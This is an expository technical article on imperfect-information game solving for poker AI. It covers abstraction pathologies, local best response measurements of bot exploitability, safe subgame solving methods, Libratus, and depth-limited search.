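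$$\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\le\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2^\alpha}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

Running CFR for longer improves a strategy's performance in the simplified game, but it doesn't limit how much worse the strategy performs in the real game, and it can even widen the gap. Sandholm notes that a solver can overfit a strategy to the simplified game, so that further improvement there makes it worse in the real one.

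*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a larger abstraction can make the agent more exploitable. The paper's simplest example is a game in which the row player has two actions, the column player has four, and the numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

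If the row player chooses B with probability $q$, they average 7 against a, $2+8q$ against b, $8-3q$ against c and $6q$ against d. In the full game, their worst-case average is highest at $q=8/9$, where c and d both give 5.33.

In an abstraction where the column player has only a and b, any $q$ of at least 5/8 guarantees the row player 7. The solver may therefore return any of these values, including 8/9, the correct one for the full game. Even the worst of them, $q=5/8$, secures 3.75 in the full game. Adding c makes the abstraction more realistic, but the only solution is now $q=6/11$, where b and c both give the row player 6.36. In the full game, the column player can reply with d and hold the row player to 3.27. Adding c made it worthwhile to play A more often, but the abstraction still lacked d, the action that punishes this.

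The same thing happens in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, with the kinds of abstraction that competition bots used. When neither player could tell a Jack from a Queen as a private card, the solution was exploitable for 272 millibets per hand, or about half a chip (a millibet is a thousandth of the first round's two-chip bet). When both players could tell all three ranks of private card apart, exploitability rose to 360 millibets. An abstract game can have several equilibria, but even the least exploitable equilibrium of this finer game was exploitable for 358. Betting abstraction produced similar cases in a no-limit version of Leduc.

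Refining the agent's abstraction is safe if the opponent's side has no abstraction. The solver then maximizes the agent's true worst-case result, and giving the agent more strategies cannot lower that maximum. Restricting the opponent during solving can do more harm than restricting the agent. Waugh and colleagues solved a version of Leduc in which the agent didn't know its private card until the shared card appeared, and even then knew only whether the two matched. Because the opponent had no such restriction, the agent was exploitable for only 219 millibets. An agent with a full view of the cards in play for it, but trained against an opponent with a simplified view, was exploitable for 491.

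Bard and colleagues found the same effects in limit hold'em, where they could compute exploitability exactly. They separately varied the number of card groups per split for the agent and for the opponent the solver assumed. The table shows five of their strategies and each one's average winnings against the nine strategies that used abstraction for both sides.

| Agent's groups | Assumed opponent's groups | Average winnings (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
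|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −16.2 | 317.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.8 | 289.2 |
| 5 | 12 | −19.7 | 234.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 19.0 | 435.8 |
| 12 | no abstraction | −11.5 | 87.3 |

Refining both players' abstractions from 5 groups to 12 reduced exploitability slightly. Sandholm also reports that finer abstractions of hold'em have usually produced better programs, so refinement can still be useful despite the pathologies. But the agent with 5 groups that trained against an opponent with 12 was less exploitable than the agent trained with 12 on both sides. The agent with 12 groups that trained against an opponent with 5 won the most and was also the most exploitable. Training against an unabstracted opponent reduced exploitability to 87.3 mbb/g, yet the resulting agent lost narrowly to the one in the first row, whose exploitability was 317.1 mbb/g. A team that wanted to win competitions therefore had little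 reason to choose the less exploitable strategy.

### How local best response works

Nobody could compute exploitability exactly in no-limit hold'em, so Lisý and Bowling devised local best response (LBR). LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against an agent without seeing the agent's private cards. It can query how the agent would play each possible pair of private cards, and it uses this to work out how likely the agent is to hold each pair. These probabilities are called the agent's range.

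1. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to every private hand that doesn't contain one of its own cards.
2. Each time the agent acts, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, LBR calculates its chance $w$ of winning against this range if both players only check or call until the end. If the pot is $P$ and calling costs $c$, calling is worth $wP-(1-w)c$. Folding is worth 0.
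4. For each bet size $b$ that it considers, LBR calculates the probability $F$ that the agent folds. It also calculates its chance $w'$ of winning against the hands with which the agent doesn't fold. The bet is worth $FP+(1-F)\,[\,w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\,]$.
5. LBR chooses the action with the highest value, and folds if no other action is worth more than 0.

A small example shows how this exploits card abstraction. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, all the cards are out, and LBR can check for free. Its hand beats 60% of the agent's range, so checking is worth 60. The agent's abstraction puts the whole range in one group, and the agent folds half the time to a bet of 100 whichever hand it holds. Betting is then worth

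$$0.5\times100+0.5\times(0.6\times200-0.4\times100)=90$$

and LBR bets. An agent that told these hands apart could fold just as often but only with losing hands. LBR would then beat only 20% of the hands that called, and the bet would be worth $50+0.5\times(0.2\times200-0.8\times100)=30$, so LBR would check.

LBR follows a legal poker strategy, so its average winnings, like any opponent's, are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability. LBR's assumption that betting will stop is often false, but this can only make it choose worse actions and win less. The players alternate seats, so the game value averages out to zero and needs no correction. The measured winnings contain some luck, so Lisý and Bowling report them with 95% confidence intervals.

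### What the competition bots lost

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean and the bots that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1. Each test used 50,000 deals. LBR and the bot played every deal twice, once in each seat, to reduce the effect of luck.

Lisý and Bowling also varied which bets LBR could make and in which of the four betting rounds it could choose its actions. In the other rounds, it always checked or called. The largest set had 56 bets, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. The last column of the table shows a fifth bot, which used no card abstraction. All figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/g.

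| LBR's bets | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call) | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot or all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bets | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Act1's highest loss was the smallest among the four competition bots, at 3,302 mbb/g with a margin of error of 122. With 97.5% confidence, each of the four is therefore exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times what it would lose by always folding. Yet when the top three bots played one another, the winning margin was always less than 24 mbb/g. These bots had simplified the game in similar ways, so their matches rarely tested what the abstractions left out.

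Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition, is missing from the table because its developers could not support the test in time. They had made the bot always choose its most probable action to save disk space, so Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable.

Most of the competition bots' losses came from card abstraction. Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb/g to LBR using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the bots rarely had to translate because their abstractions almost always included them. When Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bets in Hyperborean 2014's own abstraction, it won 4,789 mbb/g from that bot, no less than with all 56 bets. Incomplete solving explains little of the loss, because these bots were close to equilibrium in their small games.

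The fifth bot used its memory for cards instead. It distinguished every hand, but its abstraction allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of the usual 200. When LBR could make only those bets, it lost 536 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling could also compute a full best response limited to those bets, and it won only 90 mbb/g, so the bot was fairly close to equilibrium in that restricted game. When LBR could use all 56 bets in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g. With only the minimum bet, three multiples of the pot and all-in, it still won 1,849. Randomised translation reduced the bot's loss against all 56 bets only to about 1,981.

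### What LBR misses

LBR's loss to the fifth bot, from which a full best response won money with the same bets, shows how loose its lower bound can be. LBR's main fault is that it bets too early. Consider an agent that always calls. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then go all-in with any hand that has more than a 50% chance of winning. That happens in half of all hands, and those bets win about three quarters of the time. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response wins

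$$0.5\times(0.75-0.25)\times200=50\ \text{big blinds per hand}$$

LBR won only 34 because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even though later cards could change that chance. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49. The same fault explains why LBR won 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 when it could choose among 56 bets in every round, and 5,062 when it waited until later rounds to bet. An opponent trained against one particular agent can learn when to wait, so a person doesn't have to choose the rounds.

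The bets available to LBR also affect comparisons between bots. Slumbot lost 1,423 mbb/g more than Act1 when LBR used pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds, but only 461 mbb/g more when LBR had 56 bets to choose from. Each bot's loss is a lower bound on its exploitability, so neither gap measures the difference in exploitability between the two bots.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) adds a test in which LBR could use the 56 bets only in the second round. LBR won between 847 and 1,227 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot, Act1 and the fifth bot, still more than each would lose by folding every hand. Schmid's figures for Slumbot are for the 2016 version and may not apply to later versions with a different strategy.

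### Improving or avoiding abstraction

In 2014, Kroer and Sandholm introduced a general method for producing abstractions (simplified games) with a proven limit on how much worse their solutions can be in the real game. But Ganzfried notes that such algorithms worked only for a tiny poker game with a five-card deck.

Other researchers looked for better ways to group hands. To save memory, many card abstractions group hands only by their present strength and future prospects, ignoring their history. In the last round of hold'em there are no cards to come, so a hand that was strong from the start can end up in the same group as one that became strong on the final card. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last round has about 2.4 billion situations once hands that differ only in suit names are merged, but methods that ignore history can distinguish at most 20,687 of them.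 Recording the chances of winning, tying and losing in every round distinguishes about 577 million.

KrwEmd, the algorithm Fu and colleagues propose, groups hands by these records. For each round, it measures how much probability would have to move between winning, tying and losing to make two hands alike, then adds up the differences over all the rounds. With the same number of groups, KrwEmd produced less exploitable strategies than two earlier methods. This held under all four ways of weighting the rounds, whether or not the assumed opponent used abstraction. The test used a smaller poker game with 40 cards, three betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. Fu and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to no-limit hold'em but didn't measure exploitability there. Better card groups also wouldn't solve the problem of unexpected bets.

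Neural versions of CFR, such as the Deep CFR algorithm that Schmid describes, don't need fixed card groups. Fu and colleagues judge that these methods have made progress but have not surpassed Libratus, the no-limit program that beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus still used card abstraction.

Lisý and Bowling concluded that approximating an equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would require a substantially different approach. The leading programs that followed, including DeepStack and Libratus, computed new strategies during play. Claudico had already done this in the last betting round, where it could use the true pot size even after a translation error. Polk thought Claudico played best in that round.

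## When can an agent re-solve part of a game without becoming more exploitable?

Claudico used subgame solving in the last betting round, which means it computed a new strategy during play for the part of the game that the players had reached. In poker, a subgame consists of everything that can follow a particular sequence of bets and shared cards, with all the private hands the players might hold. The agent starts with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game computed in advance, and replaces it within the subgame with a strategy that can distinguish more hands. The new strategy cannot make the agent more exploitable if no private hand is worth more to the opponent than it was against the blueprint. A solver that does not enforce this condition can increase exploitability, even if it solves the subgame exactly.

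### Why the rest of the game matters

A chess program can choose a move without knowing how the position arose. In a game with hidden information, the best play in a subgame also depends on what the opponent could have won by avoiding it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss.

A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin, which earns \$0.50 if it landed Heads and costs \$0.50 if it landed Tails. Otherwise the owner plays on, and the agent guesses how the coin landed. The owner loses \$1 if the guess is right and wins \$1 if it is wrong. The agent may forfeit instead of guessing, which gives the owner \$1.

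The agent does best by guessing Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. Playing on then earns the owner 0.75 − 0.25 = \$0.50 with Heads and loses \$0.50 with Tails, the same as selling. The owner averages \$0, the value of the game. If selling instead paid \$0.50 for Tails and cost \$0.50 for Heads, the best guesses would be 75% Heads and 25% Tails, even though the guessing subgame would be the same.

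Unsafe subgame solving ignores the option to sell. It fixes the opponent's range by assuming the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose the owner's blueprint is to play on with 3/4 of Heads and 1/2 of Tails. Then 60% of the coins that reach the agent are Heads, so the solver's strategy is to guess Heads every time. An owner who knows this sells every Heads for \$0.50 and plays on with every Tails for \$1, averaging \$0.75. The agent's blueprint was to guess Heads half the time, guess Tails a quarter of the time and forfeit otherwise. That blueprint is exploitable for only \$0.50, so unsafe solving has made the agent more exploitable even though it no longer forfeits.

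Re-solving can make an agent more exploitable even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors in which player 1 secretly chooses first. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses each action a third of the time, so every reply by player 2 averages 0. A solver that treats those probabilities as fixed may therefore return "always Rock" for player 2, which loses every game if player 1 switches to Paper.

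*Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives a condition under which unsafe solving works. Suppose that whenever a strategy is exploitable for more than $\varepsilon$ in the full game, the opponent can win more than $\delta$ from it by changing only their play inside the subgame. Then solving the subgame to within $\delta$ leaves the agent exploitable for at most $\varepsilon$. Rock-Paper-Scissors fails this condition because player 1 has no decisions left in the subgame. Poker players still have bets to make, but Ganzfried and Sandholm left open whether poker satisfies the condition. Their bot used unsafe solving in the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. In hands that reached that round, this improved its results by 87 ± 50 mbb/g against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/g against Slumbot.

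### Offering the opponent the old value

Burch and colleagues developed the first method with a proof of safety, called re-solving. Let $I$ be an information set of the opponent at the start of the subgame, which in poker means one private hand. Let $v(I)$ be the most the opponent can win on average from there against the blueprint. The program builds a modified subgame, called a gadget game:

1. Chance picks the players' private hands. The probabilities reflect the deal and the agent's own earlier play, but not the opponent's earlier choices.
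2. The opponent sees their hand and either takes $v(I)$ and stops, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues as in the real game.

The program then finds an equilibrium of the gadget game and uses the agent's strategy from it in the real subgame. The agent could always limit the opponent to $v(I)$ by following the blueprint, so in an equilibrium, the opponent never expects more than $v(I)$ from entering with any hand.

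The value $v'(I)$ is the most the opponent can win from $I$ against the new strategy. Burch and colleagues proved that if $v'(I)\le v(I)$ for every $I$, playing the new strategy inside the subgame and the blueprint elsewhere is no more exploitable than playing the blueprint throughout. This is because the opponent plans earlier moves using these values, and none of them has increased. The result holds for any blueprint, but it requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, true best-response values from the real game, and an exact solution to the gadget game.

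For approximate solutions, Burch and colleagues give a weaker limit. Suppose a program re-solves both players' strategies, and the players have $n$ information sets between them at the start of the subgame. If the original strategy is exploitable for $\varepsilon_S$ in the full game and the new one for $\varepsilon_R$ in the gadget game, exploitability rises by at most

$$(n-1)\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R$$

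In the last round of hold'em, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, so the first term is 2,161 times the original exploitability. Like the bound for CFR, this bound is too loose to predict how exploitable a particular agent will be.

In Coin Toss, the owner can win \$0 with Heads and \$0.50 with Tails by playing on against the blueprint. To keep either value from rising, the agent must guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. The blueprint already meets these conditions, so the solver may return it unchanged, including the forfeits. Brown and Sandholm explain that re-solving was originally meant to save memory, not to improve strategies, because a program could store just the values $v(I)$ and reconstruct the strategy when needed.

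Requiring safety can rule out any improvement. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) consider a blueprint that always plays Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It wins 1 point from an opponent who chose Scissors, and a safe replacement must do as well against that opponent. Only always playing Rock meets this requirement, so the agent stays as exploitable as the game allows.

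### Maxmargin and reach solving

Maxmargin solving, a safe method that Schmid helped develop, was published in 2016 and aims to improve on the blueprint. The margin of an information set is the reduction in the opponent's value, $M(I)=v(I)-v'(I)$. Re-solving only requires every margin to be at least 0, while maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If the agent guesses Heads with probability $h$ and Tails with probability $1-h$, the margins in Coin Toss are $2h-1$ for Heads and $1.5-2h$ for Tails. Both are \$0.25 at $h=5/8$. The owner can still sell Heads for \$0.50 and play on with Tails for \$0.25, so the agent is exploitable for \$0.375.

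Maxmargin is as safe as re-solving. It also strictly reduces exploitability if every best response by the opponent sometimes reaches the subgame with a hand whose margin is positive.

In this example, maxmargin works too hard against Heads. An owner with Heads gets \$0 by playing on against the blueprint but \$0.50 by selling, so playing on is a mistake that gives the agent \$0.50. Brown and Sandholm call this amount a gift. The agent can let the value of playing on with Heads rise by up to \$0.50 without making it better than selling, and can use that freedom to defend against Tails. Their method, reach solving, adds the gifts $g(I)$ from the opponent's earlier decisions to the margin:

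$$M_r(I)=v(I)+g(I)-v'(I)$$

The margin for Heads becomes $2h-0.5$, and the two margins are now equal at $h=1/2$. An owner with Tails then breaks even by playing on, which reduces exploitability to \$0.25.

A program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches is effectively re-solving all of them, so it must not use the full value of the same gift in each one. Suppose that after the owner plays on, a public event leads to one of two identical guessing subgames with equal probability. The blueprint guesses Heads and Tails equally often in both. Always guessing Tails in one subgame raises the average value of playing on with Heads to \$0.50, which is no better than selling. Always guessing Tails in both raises it to \$1. Brown and Sandholm therefore divide gifts among subgames. Re-solving may also change what the opponent would have won elsewhere, which can shrink a gift, so they use only a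 lower bound on each gift.

Under these conditions, they proved a stronger result for reach solving combined with maxmargin. If a best response to the final strategy reaches some $I$ at the start of a subgame, then re-solving that subgame reduces exploitability by at least $p(I)\,M_r(I)$, where $p(I)$ is the probability that chance and the agent's own choices lead to $I$. The reduction is relative to using the blueprint in that subgame and the new solutions in the others. In Coin Toss, the best response plays on with Tails, so the reduction is at least 1/2 × \$0.50 = \$0.25, which equals the actual reduction.

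| Method in Coin Toss | Heads / Tails / Forfeit | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% / 25% / 25% | \$0.50 |
| Unsafe | 100% / 0% / 0% | \$0.75 |
| Re-solving | Several solutions | \$0.25 to \$0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% / 37.5% / 0% | \$0.375 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 50% / 50% / 0% | \$0.25 |
| Maxmargin with equilibrium values | 25% / 75% / 0% | \$0 |

The last row replaces the blueprint's values with the owner's values against the best possible guesses, which are \$0.50 for Heads and −\$0.50 for Tails. In a large game nobody knows these values exactly, but a program can estimate them. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value, maxmargin produces a strategy with exploitability of at most

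$$\varepsilon(\sigma^*)+2\Delta$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the least exploitable strategy that anyone could get by changing the blueprint only in the subgames. This theorem requires that players have no private actions, as in poker, where everyone sees the bets. It no longer guarantees that the result is at least as good as the blueprint, because large errors in the estimates can make it worse.

Estimates of a game's value can be good even when the blueprint strategy is poor. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. Opponents could beat its strategies by 112 mbb/g in one seat and 21 mbb/g in the other. Yet the game's value to the second player was 35 mbb/g in the abstraction, close to the true value of about 37 mbb/g.

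Treating an estimate as exact can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the estimated values of two of the opponent's hands are 1 and 10. One strategy reduces them to 0.99 and 9.99, while another changes them to 1.01 and 0. Maxmargin selects the first because the second gives one hand slightly more than its estimate, but the second is probably better if the estimates are uncertain. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tried replacing each alternative payoff with a random amount centred on its estimate.

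### How much subgame solving reduced exploitability

Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of these methods in smaller forms of no-limit hold'em. Flop hold'em has two betting rounds and three shared cards, and they tested a small and a large version, each with only a few bet sizes. Turn hold'em has three betting rounds and four shared cards. The blueprints used card abstraction only in the last round, and the program then re-solved that round treating every hand separately. The table shows exploitability in mbb/g, and each column heading gives the number of card groups in the blueprint's last round.

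| Method | Small flop, 200 | Small flop, 30,000 | Large flop, 200 | Large flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 60.2 | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 29.9 | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 233.5 |
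| Re-solving with estimates | 11.7 | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 76.4 |
| The same with reach solving and random payoffs | 10.2 | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 116.8 | 72.6 |

Each game also had a blueprint with 2,000 groups, making nine tests in all. In eight of them, unsafe solving beat every method with a proof of safety, often by a wide margin. In the ninth, it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8 mbb/g, which the other eight results gave little reason to expect. With 2,000 groups in the same game, it had reduced exploitability from 165.2 to 38.2 mbb/g, so starting from a better blueprint made the final strategy about ten times as exploitable.

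Methods based on estimates came close to unsafe solving in most tests and avoided its failure in the ninth. They never did worse than the blueprint, although the theorem allows that outcome. Reach solving by itself added little to maxmargin. In flop hold'em, the program had to divide each gift among 1,755 possible flops, and the share went unused in many of those subgames. Multiplying the gifts by the number of possible deals violated the conditions of the proof but reduced exploitability further in all nine tests. In another test, multiplying them by 100,000 did worse than using no gifts.

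### Replying to an unexpected bet

Subgame solving also gave agents an alternative to action translation, which maps an unexpected bet to a size in the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm's program instead computes a reply to the actual bet. It first estimates what each opposing hand could have won by sticking to the blueprint's bet sizes. It then builds a gadget game that begins just after the real bet, with the real pot, and uses that estimate as each hand's alternative payoff. The solution is meant to keep the opponent from gaining by choosing an unusual size. If the opponent later makes another bet that the new strategy doesn't cover, the program repeats the process, so the method is called nested subgame solving.

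Nested solving relies on estimates because an abstraction that omits a bet has no strategy for replying to it. The program could get a strategy from translation and offer the opponent its true value, but translated strategies are so exploitable that matching them would be a poor goal. Brown and Sandholm found that a blueprint usually needs only a few near-optimal bet sizes for the estimates to be accurate.

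They tested this in a version of flop hold'em where players could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The agent distinguished every hand, but its blueprint left out the 0.75 bet. Translating that bet with the pseudo-harmonic mapping left the agent exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Nested solving reduced this to 150.2 with re-solving, 122.0 with maxmargin and 119.1 with reach-maxmargin. Unsafe solving cannot start after a bet the blueprint never makes, because the blueprint implies no range for it. It started one decision earlier instead, which takes more computation, and reached 148.3. All of these methods left the agent roughly a tenth as exploitable as translation did, provided it had time to solve the subgame.

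### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus. They computed its blueprint by running sampled CFR on an abstraction. When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, without card abstraction, and did so again after every later bet by its opponent.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. The players split a \$200,000 prize according to their results, which gave them a reason to play well. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, with a statistical significance of 99.98%.

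Libratus's match result, like any other, doesn't limit how much a better opponent could win. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in the smaller games, and those results do not carry over to Libratus. Its nested solving also used estimated values, so the guarantee of being no more exploitable than the blueprint did not apply.

### Choosing among safe solutions

A gadget game can have many equilibria with the same value, but Kubíček and colleagues show that some leave the agent much more exploitable in the full game than others. If an opponent with a particular hand prefers the alternative payoff, they never enter the subgame with that hand in the solver's calculation. The solution then need not play well against that hand, although a real opponent may enter with it. In Coin Toss, re-solving can return any strategy that guesses Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter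 of the time. The least exploitable of these is 50/50, with an exploitability of \$0.25. Maxmargin's is \$0.375, contrary to a common belief that maxmargin is always better.

Kubíček and colleagues propose a gadget game sequential equilibrium, which requires every opposing hand to enter the subgame with at least a tiny probability. This minimum is $\epsilon$ times a chosen weight, called the prior, and the equilibrium is the limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks to 0. The solver then has to play well against hands that would otherwise stay out, but it still can't give any hand more than its old value. They suggest setting the prior to the probabilities with which the opponent reaches the subgame in the blueprint. Unsafe solving makes the same assumption about the opponent, but here the assumption only affects which safe strategy the solver chooses.

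The agent's exploitability depends on the choice of prior. In Coin Toss, the blueprint's owner plays on more often with Heads than with Tails, so this prior leads the agent to guess Heads 75% of the time. The agent stops forfeiting but is still exploitable for \$0.50, the same as the blueprint. A prior with more weight on Tails would produce the 50/50 strategy.

Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a game in which players secretly bid cards for prizes. For each game, they used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones. The refinement never increased exploitability and sometimes more than halved it, but CFR needed more iterations to converge. Re-solving gained more than maxmargin did, and in Leduc, refined re-solving did better than maxmargin. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved.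 Re-solving with the blueprint prior did about as well as unsafe solving or better, and kept its guarantee. Kubíček and colleagues haven't yet applied the refinement to Texas hold'em.

These experiments used games small enough for CFR to work through every possible hidden position in a subgame. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) removes the need to do this by continuing to train a neural network during play. One extra network generates possible hidden positions, and another learns when the opponent would take the alternative payoff. The safety theorem still applies, but only if training converges to an equilibrium and each new solution builds on the previous one.

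The researchers also prove a limit that doesn't need a gadget game. It applies when training penalises the agent for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. If the reference strategy is exploitable for $\varepsilon$, the largest payoff is $R$ and the weight of the penalty is $\eta$, then solving the whole game with the penalty gives an exploitability of at most

$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}$$

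The limit is 0.21 when payoffs are up to 1 point, the reference strategy is exploitable for 0.01, and the weight is 1. An agent that re-solves only separate subgames in this way can exceed that limit.

In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc and Battleship, Kubicek and colleagues found that every method improved highly exploitable blueprints, and re-solving improved them most. But with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, re-solving slightly increased exploitability. They suggest that training had not converged in the earlier subgames, so errors accumulated, and that sampling and the estimated alternative payoffs added noise. In games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, they could only measure results against the blueprint, and unsafe solving often won more than re-solving.

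## Does the guarantee survive when search stops before the end of the game?

Libratus re-solved hands only from the third betting round on, because its solver always searched to the end of the game and earlier subgames were too large for that. For the first two rounds, it used a table of strategies that took millions of core hours to compute. Depth-limited solving makes search practical from the first action by looking only a few actions ahead and using estimated values for everything after that, as a chess program does.

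A depth-limited solver can still have a proven limit on its exploitability, but only if its estimates are accurate for every range (the probabilities of a player's possible hands) that arises during the search. Researchers have measured low exploitability in small games. In full no-limit hold'em, where programs get their estimates from neural networks, nobody has been able to check whether the estimates are that accurate.

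### Why one value per position is not enough

In chess, a position has the same value no matter how the players reached it, so a program needs only one number per position. Brown and colleagues used Rock-Paper-Scissors+ to show why one number is not enough when information is hidden. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and then player 2 chooses. If player 1 searches one move ahead, the search stops at three positions, one for each choice. In equilibrium, player 2 plays Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%, and against that mix each of player 1's choices has an average payoff of 0.

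The search therefore finds that all three moves are worth 0. Every mixture of them is also worth 0, so the search may return "always Rock", which loses 1 point per game to an opponent who plays Paper. The three values are correct as long as player 2 keeps playing 40/40/20 whatever player 1 does. A real opponent would adapt, so the value of a move depends on how often player 1 chooses it, which a single number per position can't represent.

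### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

One way to repair the search is to let the opponent adapt at the depth limit. In the method that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, the opponent picks one of several strategies for the rest of the game at that point, and each strategy gives the position a different value. The opponent must make the same choice at every position in an information set because they cannot tell those positions apart.

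In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the opponent could choose among always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. The position after player 1 plays Rock then has values of 0, −1 and 2 for player 1, one for each opponent strategy. The values at the three positions make up the payoffs of the whole game, so the solver can find the 40/40/20 strategy.

Brown and colleagues proved that this works in any two-player zero-sum game under ideal conditions. Let $\sigma_1^*$ be an equilibrium strategy for the agent, and suppose the agent has followed it so far. To find an equilibrium strategy for the part of the game it is searching, the solver needs to know only:

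- the most the opponent can win against $\sigma_1^*$ with each private hand they might hold at the start of the search, and
- the average result at each position at the depth limit, for every deterministic strategy the opponent might use from there, if the agent continues with $\sigma_1^*$.

The proof relies on the fact that every strategy is a mixture of deterministic strategies, so an opponent who can choose among all the deterministic ones can play the rest of the game in any way. Against such an opponent, no strategy does better than $\sigma_1^*$ in the worst case. The solver could return $\sigma_1^*$, so anything else it returns must be just as good. The values at the start of the search act as the alternative payoffs in a gadget game, which stop the opponent from gaining by changing their earlier play.

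Real programs cannot meet these conditions in large games, because $\sigma_1^*$ is unknown and there are far too many deterministic strategies to consider. A program therefore uses its blueprint in place of $\sigma_1^*$ and lets the opponent choose among only a few strategies. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten strategies at 100 information sets still allow $10^{100}$ combinations.

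Brown and colleagues built these sets of strategies in two ways. The bias approach alters the opponent's blueprint. One version multiplies the probability of folding by 10, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. An opponent who folds a hand 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30% would then fold it 53% of the time, call 32% and raise 16%. Other versions favour calling or raising. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, these altered strategies would still be best responses to the agent's blueprint, because players in equilibrium mix only actions that are equally good.

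In the self-generative approach, the opponent's only choice at first is its blueprint. The program solves the depth-limited game, finds a best response to the solution, adds that response to the opponent's choices and solves the game again. The table shows how this could go in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where several solutions tie until the last step.

| Strategies the opponent can choose | A solution the search may return | Its exploitability |
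|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | Always Rock | 1 |
| The same, plus always Paper | Always Scissors | 2 |
| The same, plus always Rock | Always Paper | 2 |
| The same, plus always Scissors | 40/40/20 | 0 |

Exploitability rises before it falls in this example, so adding one more strategy doesn't always help. An inexact blueprint can also make the agent play too cautiously, because a generated strategy may win more against the agent's blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint does. Brown and colleagues correct this by lowering the values of generated strategies until they do no better than the opponent's blueprint.

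One experiment measured exploitability in flop hold'em when the opponent opens with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, but the agent's abstraction contains only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. The agent searched to the end of the first betting round. It estimated the value of each position at that point by averaging the stored values of the matching positions after bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. Once the shared cards were dealt, it solved the rest of the game with safe subgame solving.

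With only one value per position, the agent was more exploitable than if it had translated the bet to a known size. With more values it was much less exploitable than with translation, and with 16 it was almost as hard to exploit as an agent whose abstraction had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better but required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

The same method produced Modicum, a program for full no-limit hold'em that took 700 core hours to prepare and ran on a four-core processor. It played against Baby Tartanian8, which had taken about 2 million core hours to compute. Modicum lost by 10 ± 8 mbb/g when it used one value per position and won by 6 ± 5 mbb/g when it used several.

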